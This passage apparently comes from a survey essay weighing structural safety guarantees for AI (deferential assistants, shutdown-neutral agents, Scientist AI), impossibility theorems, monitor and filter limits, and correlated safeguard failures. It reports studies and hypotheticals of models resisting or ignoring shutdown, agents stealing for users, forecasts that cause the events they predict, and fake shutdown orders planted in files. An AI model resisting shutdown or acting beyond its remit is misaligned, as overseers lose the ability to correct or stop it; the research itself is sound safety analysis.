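The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights *α*₁ > *α*₂ > … > *α*₅ far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. Suppose *B* = 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An assistant that acts without approval loses 20 points for deference. It can gain at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, a total of 19, so it waits whatever the task is. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps.

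A real system would have to learn these scores, so Nayebi also allows for errors. If the learned total differs from the true one by at most *ε*_model, and the assistant's plan is within *ε*_ctrl of the best one, then

Pr(failure) ≤ *C*(*ε*_ctrl + 4*ε*_model),

where *C* gets smaller as the gaps between the weights widen. With the weights above, and assuming that an irreversible step costs at least 0.5 on the caution score, *C* is 3.2. If both errors are at most 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 16%.

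The learned total must be this accurate in every possible situation. The theorem uses the largest error, although Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared, which is an average. A network can do well on average in tests and still be badly wrong in a rare case. Nayebi fairly describes the remaining difficulty as the ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering enough data and generalising from it, but this leaves the hardest part of alignment unsolved, since no amount of test data puts a limit on the worst case.

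The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It uses a discount factor *γ*, the value of a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. One condition of the theorem is that the margin protecting caution, which is less than *α*₄, must exceed 2*B*_max·*γ*/(1 − *γ*). Here *B*_max is the sum of all the weights, with the last multiplied by *B*, so it is more than 4*α*₄. The condition can therefore hold only if *γ* is below 1/9, which means an agent that barely plans ahead. The bound on failure also includes the factor

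1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + …,

with one term for each round. When *γ* is below 1/9, this factor is more than 90 after three rounds and more than 400 million after ten. For an agent that works for hours, the theorem as stated promises almost nothing.

In Nayebi's design, any agent that the assistant creates must inherit the same five scores, so the guarantee covers successors too. If an attacker overwrites the scores, the guarantee no longer applies, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. Auditors can still check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

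Obedience also does not make an assistant beneficial. People can approve a harmful action, so Nayebi's proof that the assistant does more good than harm assumes that they always refuse actions they should expect to be harmful. People could easily become less careful if the assistant asks permission for everything.

### An agent that does not care when it stops

Thornley avoids the knife edge by dropping the assumption behind it, that an agent can compare any two outcomes. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" (possible lives of the agent) of the same length. An agent that wants paperclips would prefer a short life with five paperclips to a short life with four. But it would have no preference between any short life and any long one, however many paperclips each contained. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so having no preference means choosing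 at random.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one would not do something as alarming as choosing at random whether to resist shutdown, because real agents never choose directly between the two. Every option leaves some chance of each, and a competent agent does not give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Similarly, if you liked every flavour at an ice cream shop equally, you would not bribe the owner to rig a wheel that picks one. So the agent will never give anything up to change how long it is likely to live, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

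In one of his examples, an agent knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting costs it one paperclip:

| Option | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it an expected total of 1.8 paperclips, compared with 1.2 if it allows shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because doing so produces more paperclips whether shutdown comes early (1 rather than 0) or late (3 rather than 2).

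A neutral agent is guaranteed never to resist shutdown when some way of allowing it is at least as good as resisting for every possible length of life, and better for at least one. Thornley thinks this condition nearly always holds, since resisting uses up time and energy. The guarantee does not require the agent to have good aims, so it is useful as a backup if alignment fails.

Thornley also describes cases where the guarantee does not apply or does not help enough:

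- An agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Having several buttons in different places would make this unlikely to matter.
- An agent that resists and survives may take this as evidence that it is powerful. If it then expects to make 10 paperclips later instead of 2, resisting looks better for long lives, and neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only cheaply, and so to have little chance of success.
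- An agent might build a robot in advance that will keep it running only if it gets good news. Long lives would then include more of the lucky cases and look better on average. Thornley replies that the agent would have to commit itself beforehand, which is also costly.

Neutral agents are also reckless. In another example, an agent can earn a user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it keeps running, it will earn $100 more either way, but theft makes early shutdown 99% likely. The agent steals because theft earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. The user can expect about $3 instead of $100. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which is true as long as the first theft is not a catastrophe.

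Thorstad thinks this is a serious drawback, since a longer life often lets the agent do more good. In simple grid games, a neutral agent may pass up any number of coins it could have collected by delaying shutdown. Whether training agents to be neutral is still worthwhile depends on how likely they are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad considers that likelihood unproven.

Researchers have begun to train such agents. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* describes training small game-playing agents and two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by rewarding them less for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. The language models then answered a new kind of multiple-choice question, in which they could give something up to delay shutdown. The average probability of choosing to do so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from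 42% to 23% for Llama.

The result is encouraging because training had not included questions like these. But the theorem covers agents that never give anything up to delay shutdown, and a model that does so 30% of the time does not meet its conditions. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown even when it would give up nothing by delaying, so it had not learned exactly the intended rule. The models only chose between written options, and nobody tested whether they would disable a real off-switch.

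An exact copy of a neutral agent is neutral, but a reply in the post's comments concedes that the structure of the agent's preferences guarantees nothing about other agents it might build. The agent would not make an extra effort to hide them, so people might notice them in time.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical design, Scientist AI, in 2025. Bengio later founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. As Dung and Mai describe the design, one part of the system forms theories that explain observations, and another uses them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. The system does not plan or act in the world. Deception and resistance to shutdown are useful for pursuing goals, so a system that only explains and predicts should have no use for them.

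The long-term plan is to train both parts from scratch to approximate Bayesian probabilities, which weigh each theory by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose the system gives 90% probability to a theory on which an experiment is harmless and 10% to one on which it causes a disaster. Averaging over both theories gives a 10% risk of disaster, which the system would miss if it relied only on the more probable theory. A system that averages in this way could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by blocking any action whose estimated risk exceeded, say, one in a million.

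Dung and Mai call the safety argument a "bet", which seems right. A theorem could show that exact Bayesian probabilities have certain properties, but a neural network only approximates those probabilities, and its errors may be largest for unfamiliar actions.

A common objection is that people could use the predictor to make an agent. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to make them rich, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could run this loop without a person. The predictor still has no goals, but it and the program together form an agent. The guarantee therefore covers only the predictor, not the systems people build around it.

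Agency might also return through training. For example, the system might publish forecasts about a bank, and depositors might believe them. If it forecasts a 5% chance of collapse, the chance is 5%. If it forecasts 99%, depositors panic and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but squared error, a common scoring rule, gives an average penalty of 0.0475 for the first and only 0.0099 for the second. Training on accuracy alone would therefore reward the system for causing the collapse. Developers can avoid this by training only on events that the system's answers could not have influenced, but they would have to keep doing so after release.

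### What a structural guarantee has to state

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any claimed guarantee:

- What property does it promise, and for how long? A bound on one choice may say little about 10,000.
- What must be true of the learned system? Nayebi's proof needs a limit on the worst error, and tests mostly measure average error.
- Does the guarantee survive further learning and self-modification? The robot in the off-switch game may stop deferring just because it has become more confident.
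- Does it cover successors and copies? A thousand copies of a quantilizer carry up to a thousand times the risk of one.
- Who can check it, and how? A proof about an ideal agent does not help until somebody can show that the real one matches it.

| Proposal | Property | Assumptions about the learned system | Learning and self-modification | Successors and copies | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
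| Quantilizer | Each choice is at most 1/*q* times as harmful as a trusted one | It imitates the trusted distribution accurately, even for rare actions | Holds only while the sampling rule and distribution stay the same | Risks add up across copies; successors not covered | Developers can inspect the rule, but rare harms are hard to measure |
| Off-switch game | The agent waits for a person when unsure | Its assumptions about people do not rule out the truth | Weakens as the agent grows more certain | Not covered | Someone able to read the agent's beliefs |
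| Nayebi's assistant | It waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps | Errors are small in every situation | Fails if anyone alters the scores | Covered if successors inherit the scores | Auditors, for a fixed number of steps |
| Thornley's agents | They never pay to delay shutdown | They have no preference at all between lives of different lengths | Argued for, not proved | Exact copies covered, other successors not | Testers, for the choices they try |
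| Scientist AI | It has no goals of its own | It approximates the right probabilities, and training does not reward influence | Depends on how later training works | Does not cover agents that people build with it | Testers can check forecasts, but not easily the absence of goals |

Every proposal states a property, but none satisfactorily answers all the other questions. Nayebi comes closest to answering the question about successors. Thornley's assumptions are probably the easiest to test, since anyone can observe how long a life an agent chooses.

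Nobody appears to have demonstrated any of these guarantees in a frontier-scale model. The 8-billion-parameter models trained with Thornley's method are small by current standards and meet his conditions only approximately. Dung and Mai say it will take substantial research to find out whether Scientist AI can be combined with the way developers train leading models today.

Current models usually stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, inserted shutdown requests into records of software tasks and gave seven models a way to verify who had sent the requests. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set.

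In a separate test without verification, the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read as they worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none. A guarantee of obedience must therefore specify whose orders count, or anyone who can plant a message can switch the system off. Being able to check an order did not ensure obedience. In recorded sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

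## The case that no general guarantee is possible

A guarantee that a system will obey shutdown orders, or keep a tank from overflowing, covers one property under assumptions that someone has to check. Some researchers think guarantees will never get much broader than this, and that no method could ensure that a general AI system will do what people intend wherever they use it.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody could certify that a system meets a target in open-ended use, and that individually aligned systems may still do harm together. He accepts that developers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions.

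### A target that moves

Großmann objects to calling a system misaligned just because something bad happened. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, this was probably what its users wanted. If transformers caused great harm decades later, anyone who judged by results alone would then have to call the invention misaligned. To test for alignment, people must therefore fix the target in advance.

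Großmann sees three obstacles to doing so. People disagree about what they want, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of it, and their wishes change, partly because of AI. For example, people who use AI agents every day may become more willing to let agents act alone. An agent that would have overstepped last year might then count as aligned without having changed itself.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could write down "human values" once and for all. They are weaker reasons to doubt that people can specify something narrower, such as a list of actions an agent is allowed to take, and Großmann agrees that people can do this. He also considers a proposal to align AI with principles that people choose through a fair process, which he finds more plausible, but he says people would then have to define a fair process. That is true, but the definition may not have to be perfect,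 since countries hold elections without having settled what a perfectly fair one would be.

### Checking every possible program

Even a precise definition of harm would not be enough, according to Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. Their proof is short:

1. Suppose someone has a program, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always works out correctly whether running program *R* on input *D* will hurt people.
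2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and run them in isolation so that they can't hurt anyone. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program hurts people if and only if *T* finishes.
4. Harm could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

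Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every "non-trivial" property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. No checker can decide such a property correctly for all programs. If alignment is a property of how a system responds to inputs, the theorem covers it.

The theorem rules out a checker that works on all programs. Every checker gets at least one program wrong or never finishes checking it, but that program can differ from one checker to another. The theorem also covers only what a program does, not how it is written. No checker can always determine whether a program will ever open a network connection, but a simple one can detect whether the code contains any instruction for opening one. A developer who rejects every program with such an instruction will never approve one that connects, as long as there is no other way to connect.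 The developer will also reject some programs that contain the instruction but would never use it.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and allows it otherwise*. Their theorem rules out a control that always does both, but it leaves room for a more cautious one that sometimes blocks harmless actions.

They consider restricting AI to programs that people can verify, but reject the idea, arguing that a superintelligence would use a programming language able to express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But people can still write verifiable programs in such a language. The seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, is written in C and has been verified. The point about inputs is stronger, because the more of the world a system responds to, the harder it is to state what should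 happen in every case.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to a puzzle called the busy beaver. The puzzle is to find, among all simple machines that have a given number of internal states and eventually stop, the one that writes the most symbols. No program can solve it for every number of states. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five states had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, and the winner was a machine from 1989 that runs for 47,176,870 steps. So people can solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, but this one took 35 years even though the machines had only five states.

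### Networks that are too large to check

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that the theorem does not strictly apply to language models that read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. For these models, the obstacle is how long a check could take.

Many neural networks use units called ReLUs, which output max(0, *x*). *Reluplex*, which introduced a tool and used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, also proves that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is quick to confirm once found, but a method for finding one quickly in every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems with no known fast solution.

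A small example shows why. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU can therefore express "*x* or *y*". By combining such units, with others to check that each input is exactly 0 or 1, someone can turn a huge logic puzzle into a network. Asking whether any input gives a certain output is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

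This result covers all ReLU networks and all properties expressible as linear limits on inputs and outputs, such as "if the other aircraft is at least this far away, this score stays below that value". Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that *Reluplex* often doesn't have to split a problem into cases at all. The theorem therefore does not show that checking any particular network will be slow.

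Agarwal combines these results with a limit on testing, and argues that no checker can be *sound*, *complete* and *tractable* at once. A sound checker never certifies a misaligned system, a complete checker never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable checker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal illustrates the limit on testing with a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is above a threshold *θ*. The system counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. Suppose a tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A system with *θ* = 0.04 and one with *θ* = 0.06 give the same answers every time, but only the first is aligned. A tester who wants never to approve a bad system must reject both. More generally, for any *n* test inputs, the boundary between aligned and misaligned can be placed so that such a tester wrongly rejects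 aligned systems covering at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the range of *θ*, which is 5% with nine tests.

The example also exposes a gap in the argument. Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, so the checker could read *θ* and compare it with 0.05. The proof assumes that the checker can only try inputs and look at the answers. Even then, a tester who knew the standard could try 0.05 and settle every case except *θ* = 0.05 exactly. The argument therefore shows a limit on testing from outside and does not apply to proofs based on a system's design. The three aims still conflict for ReLU networks, because NP-completeness is enough to cause the conflict, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution.

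Agarwal accepts that a checker can have any two of the three properties. For safety, completeness is the obvious one to give up, since a wrongly rejected system does no harm. But developers would lose that system's potential benefits, and if the checker rejected every useful system, they would probably stop using it.

### Choosing a system that can be checked

A developer needs to check only the system they plan to use. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts Rice's theorem and concludes that developers should build AI from parts with proven properties, instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to align it.

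The argument starts with programs that always finish. A single layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. If the input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs and have a "judge" program assess every output. If alignment means always satisfying the judge, then whether the network is aligned is decidable. Checking every input is still far out of reach, since a message of 100 characters at 8 bits each has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions.

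Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. Every output that leaves the system then satisfies the judge. This barrier provides a structural guarantee, but it doesn't change what the network was trying to do. Somebody also has to write the judge, which they consider the main practical difficulty.

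The guarantee can fail when an agent feeds a model's output back into the model. The loop may run forever, and a judge that assesses answers one at a time does not assess their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They claim that if a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if its inputs are also limited in size. With unlimited inputs, a program could take a number *n*, run some other program for *n* steps, and print "bad" if that program has finished. It always stops, but deciding whether it could ever print "bad" would require solving the halting problem.

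Their main point still holds after this correction, because developers can limit both running time and input size. A more serious objection is that developers of large models do not choose a network the way an engineer chooses a design, because training produces the network and they find out afterwards what they have. They could train for checkability, or put an uncheckable network inside a checkable frame, as the judge design does, but they cannot assume that a capable network will be easy to verify.

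Like Yudkowsky, Yao (2025) takes worst cases seriously in *The Alignment Trap* because a capable system with the wrong goals would search for gaps in its safeguards. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but the paper's theorems also concern the worst case over *systems*. An attacker who searches for bad inputs to a network does not make that network impossible to verify.

### Whether small error rates escape the theorems

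Most people would accept a system that fails extremely rarely, so it matters whether the impossibility covers near-perfect safety as well as perfect safety. Yao claims that it does, and that for any sufficiently complex system, a tolerance of one failure in a billion "falls squarely within this intractable region".

Yao's proof does not support this. It turns a logic formula with *m* yes-or-no variables into a system that takes *m*-bit inputs and behaves unsafely on any input that makes the formula false. If the formula is not always true, the system is unsafe on at least one of its 2^*m* inputs. Telling a perfectly safe system from one that fails on a single input is therefore as hard as telling whether the formula is always true, a problem with no known fast solution. But the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−*m*, a threshold that shrinks as the system gets more complex.

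For a tolerance of one in a billion, the proof works only for systems with at most 29 input bits. Such a system has at most about 537 million possible inputs, few enough to test one by one. At 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text, the tolerance is already too large for the proof to apply. Greater complexity therefore moves the tolerance out of Yao's intractable region, the opposite of what Yao claims.

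Yao also offers a general theorem that impossibility results for perfect safety carry over to any small error rate, but its proof has an error. The theorem relies on the claim that if perfectly safe settings make up a zero share of a system's possible settings, then so do nearly safe ones. A dial that sets a machine's error rate anywhere from 0 to 1 is a counterexample. The machine is perfect only at exactly 0, which is a zero share of the dial, but its error rate is 1% or less on 1% of the dial. Yao's proof treats the systems with at most a larger error rate as a subset of those with at most a smaller one, when the second group is a subset of the first.

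The argument that safe settings make up a zero share of all settings has a similar fault. It assumes that a tiny change can make any safe network unsafe, which is false for a network that is safe by a comfortable margin. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 simple systems with random settings, 186 (0.372%) were nearly safe, with less than a 1% chance of causing harm. Yao presents this as evidence that such systems are rare, but their share is not zero, and training does not pick settings at random.

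Großmann argues only that even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. None of this shows that a failure rate of one in a billion is achievable, or that anyone could confirm it.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Melo and colleagues rely on composition, the principle that a whole has a property if each part has it and the way of joining the parts preserves it. Großmann claims that alignment in general "does not compose".

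Certificates for a single agent can fail in the same way. *CAGE* (2026) considers an agent that relies on two pieces of information, either of which could be wrong. Suppose a computer controls a crane that may lift 100 kg in dry weather and 90 kg in wet. The scale may read up to 5 kg low, and the weather report may be mistaken. The scale reads 88 kg and the reported weather is dry. If only the scale is wrong, the crane lifts at most 93 kg in dry weather, and if only the report is wrong, it lifts 88 kg in wet weather. Both loads are within the limits, so checking each error separately finds no problem. But if both are wrong, the crane may lift 93 kg in wet weather, which is unsafe. Engineers can avoid this by checking both errors together, but only if they know they need to.

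Großmann's examples involve many systems. In one experiment he cites, organisations of agents trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but followed the principles less well. In another example, police use a program that sends officers to areas with more recorded crime. More officers record more crime, so the program sends even more officers there, even if every record is accurate. He concedes that none of the multi-agent studies he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

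Whether a guarantee about each system also holds for the group depends on the property guaranteed. If two programs each never write outside a shared folder, the two together never will. But two agents that each stay within a £100 budget may together spend £200. Avoiding harm to society is more like staying within the budget, because the total harm also depends on how people react and what other systems do. This argument mostly concerns the results of what AI systems do rather than their aims, since every agent in a harmful group may still be trying to do what its own user wants.

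### Monitors and filters face limits too

Even if nobody can prove that a general system is safe, the theorems do not favor layers of imperfect protection, because they apply to those protections as well. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues rules out a perfect monitor that predicts whether a program is about to cause harm, just as it rules out a perfect inspection beforehand. Agarwal's argument about thresholds applies only to testing, which supporters of layering depend on more than supporters of proof do.

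Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that there can be language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some codes are too hard to break in practice. In some settings, filtering a model's answers is just as hard. They conclude that developers cannot leave judgement to external filters that have no access to the model's internals.

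The result shows that such models are possible, but not that today's models are among them. Where it applies, adding filters will not help, because ten efficient filters in a row amount to one larger efficient filter, which the theorem also covers. The same reasoning extends the result of Alfonseca and colleagues to any number of monitors, since a program that runs them all is itself a single program.

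Supporters of layering can fairly reply that they never promised perfection. A theorem that every filter sometimes fails does not establish how often, and layers that stop nearly everything may be well worth having. Supporters of narrow or probabilistic guarantees, including those who want proofs relative to a model of the world, can make the same reply. The theorems count against claims of a method that always works for every system, but choosing between proofs and layers requires other evidence.

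### Managing the risk or not building at all

People who agree that no general guarantee exists differ on what to do. Großmann recommends treating AI safety as a continuing job in which developers and institutions watch how AI affects society, reassess which uses need restricting, and keep whoever deploys an agent accountable for what it does. For instance, if agents flooded a public consultation with comments, the developers and the agency running the consultation should work out a response together. He warns that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay protections that people already need.

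Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, conclude instead that people should not build such systems. Yampolskiy notes that computer scientists usually check whether a problem is solvable before investing in solutions. He argued in 2021 that nobody had shown that general AI can be controlled, even in principle. Ellen compares alignment researchers to inventors who kept building new perpetual motion machines.

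Ellen, drawing on the work of Forrest Landry, also argues that the outcome would be fatal. To stay aligned, an AI must detect the effects of its actions, compare them with its goals and correct any errors. Its hardware is finite, so it will miss most of those effects. If the AI also maintains and replaces its own parts, versions whose side effects happen to help machinery survive will tend to spread, whatever anyone intended. Machinery tolerates temperatures and pressures that would kill people, so the planet would drift towards conditions in which people cannot live. Landry estimates this would take less than 500 years.

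One critic replied that an aligned AI would foresee this drift and prevent it. Ellen answered that this assumes the degree of control in dispute. That is fair, but his own argument needs more than the premise that control is incomplete. A human body keeps its temperature steady by correcting the overall level, without tracking every molecule. Ellen accepts that the question is whether people can have more control than they need. He has not measured either amount, and neither can be calculated from Rice's theorem or the results on neural networks.

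The choice between the two responses depends partly on whether society could recover from a failure. Großmann's approach suits harms that people can see and repair, such as a flooded consultation. It offers much less against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. If the chance of such a disaster is too high, or nobody can show that it is low enough, that is sufficient reason not to build a system that could cause one, even without a theorem.

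## Whether different safeguards fail together

Estimating how likely a disaster is requires knowing how often safeguards fail at the same time, and this is the first point of disagreement. Millidge's case for layering depends on safeguards failing independently. Critics doubt that they do, and supporters of structural guarantees want developers to demonstrate it. Software engineers had the same disagreement decades ago and were able to test the assumption.

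### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people separately write programs from the same specification. A computer runs them all on each input and uses the answer most of them give. The Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used a pair for signalling, and turned the lights red if they disagreed. Engineers hoped that people who worked apart would make unrelated mistakes.

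Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

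The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 126 of the million tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, an excess of about 100 standard deviations, which is far too large to be chance. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

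Writing the programs at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they failed together 325 times.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Roughly half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The student with the most experience of this type of software made several of these shared faults.

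Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, so the programs that pass would be more alike than the ones people first wrote. This second possibility is more worrying for anyone who tests safeguards before using them.

Programs that share a fault do not always fail together, though. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight tests.

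The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Suppose that a proportion *θ*(*x*) of all the programs people might write would fail on input *x*. This is the input's difficulty. If two programs come from separate authors, the chance that both fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

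E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term on the right is the average failure rate squared, which is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard.

For example, suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of them and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.05², or 0.25%, of inputs. Instead, both fail on 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, ten times as many. When the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 5% to 50%.

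This problem remains even when failure rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee considered a pattern of difficulty that they thought plausible, in which a single program fails about twice in 10,000 uses. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen in their model.

In the example above, adding programs still helps if one correct program is enough, because each extra one halves the chance that all of them fail. With ten programs, that chance is about one in 10,000, far below the 5% for a single program. If the failures were independent, it would be about one in ten trillion. Adding programs stops helping only on inputs that every program gets wrong.

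Majority voting can be less reliable than a single program. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a single program is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three about 65%, and a majority vote of five about 68%. A barrier that can stop an action on its own avoids this problem, because a majority that misses the danger cannot outvote it. It may also stop many more harmless actions.

The model applies to AI safeguards if inputs are attempts to do harm and an attempt's difficulty is how easily it gets past a safeguard. But Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, and a system searching for gaps in the safeguards would pick the hard ones. In the example, an attacker who sends only hard inputs gets past both safeguards 25% of the time, though a tester using typical inputs would measure a rate of 2.5%.

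### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from the same population of programmers, so they all find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if developers deliberately use different methods. Let *θ*_A and *θ*_B be the difficulty of an input for programs made by methods A and B. The chance that one program of each kind fails on the same input is

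E[*θ*_A] E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, but unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose method A fails half the time on one tenth of inputs, and method B fails half the time on a *different* tenth. Each has a failure rate of 5%, as before, but they never fail together. This is better than the 0.25% joint failure rate we would expect if their failures were independent.

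A second copy of a good safeguard may therefore add less protection than a mediocre safeguard with different weaknesses. Hardware behaves similarly. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood points out that components whose failure rates vary with their surroundings tend to fail together, and shows that deliberately different components could in theory fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

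Making safeguards fail together less often than they would if they were independent takes luck or good knowledge of where each method is weak. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to spread different methods across certain systems that need only one version to work. For systems that need two out of three versions to work, they found no simple rule that avoids conditions nobody can check in practice.

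### How much a shared cause matters

Sometimes safeguards fail together because of a single event, such as a stolen password or a bug in software that they all use. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Even a rare event of this kind limits how reliable a developer can claim a stack of safeguards is.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed control system for generative AI, proves a simple version of this limit. Suppose that a shared cause arises with probability at most *g*, and that whenever it is absent, the safeguards fail independently with probabilities of at most *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*. Then

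P(all fail) ≤ *g* + (1 − *g*) *p*₁*p*₂…*pₙ*.

The proof assumes the worst about the shared cause, that it defeats every safeguard, and multiplies the separate rates only for the remaining cases.

Suppose the ten safeguards in Dung and Mai's example, which each fail one time in ten, also share a cause of failure that occurs with probability 1%. The bound on the probability that all ten fail is then almost exactly 1%, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ if they fail independently. The first three safeguards bring the bound down to about 1.1%, and the other seven together lower it by only another 0.1 percentage points. A developer who wants to promise a failure rate of one in a million must show that the shared cause is at least that rare, however good the individual safeguards are.

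The true rate may be lower than the bound, because a shared cause may weaken safeguards without defeating them. In the earlier example, 10% of inputs are hard, so the bound for two programs is 10%, but both fail on only 2.5% of inputs. A developer who knows how much the shared cause weakens each safeguard can claim the lower figure.

Even a moderate correlation matters when failures are rare. If two safeguards fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

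*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, independence gives one joint failure in 10,000. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 31.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Recruiting 27 programmers was slow, but AI agents can now write many programs quickly. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding tools running 23 models between them. Each combination of tool and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in all. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

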